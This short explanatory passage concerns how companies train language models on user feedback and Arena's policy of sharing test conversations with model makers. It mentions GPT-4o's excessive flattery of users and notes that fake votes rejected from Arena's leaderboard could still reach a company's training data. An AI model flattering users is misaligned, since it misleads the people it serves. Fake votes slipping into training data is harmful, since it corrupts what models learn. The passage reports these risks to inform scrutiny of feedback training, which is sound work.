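Companies disclose little about how they train language models on feedback. Hillel and colleagues write that companies often use ratings by ordinary users, and they cite OpenAI's April 2025 account of excessive flattery in GPT-4o as an example of a company disclosing the risks. They could not establish what filters any company applies. Under its policy, Arena shares conversations from tests of unreleased models with the companies that made them, to help improve those models. It removes personal information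 first, but the policy does not mention removing conversations whose votes its filters have rejected. Arena could therefore exclude a fake vote from its leaderboard while the conversation behind it still ends up in a company's training data.
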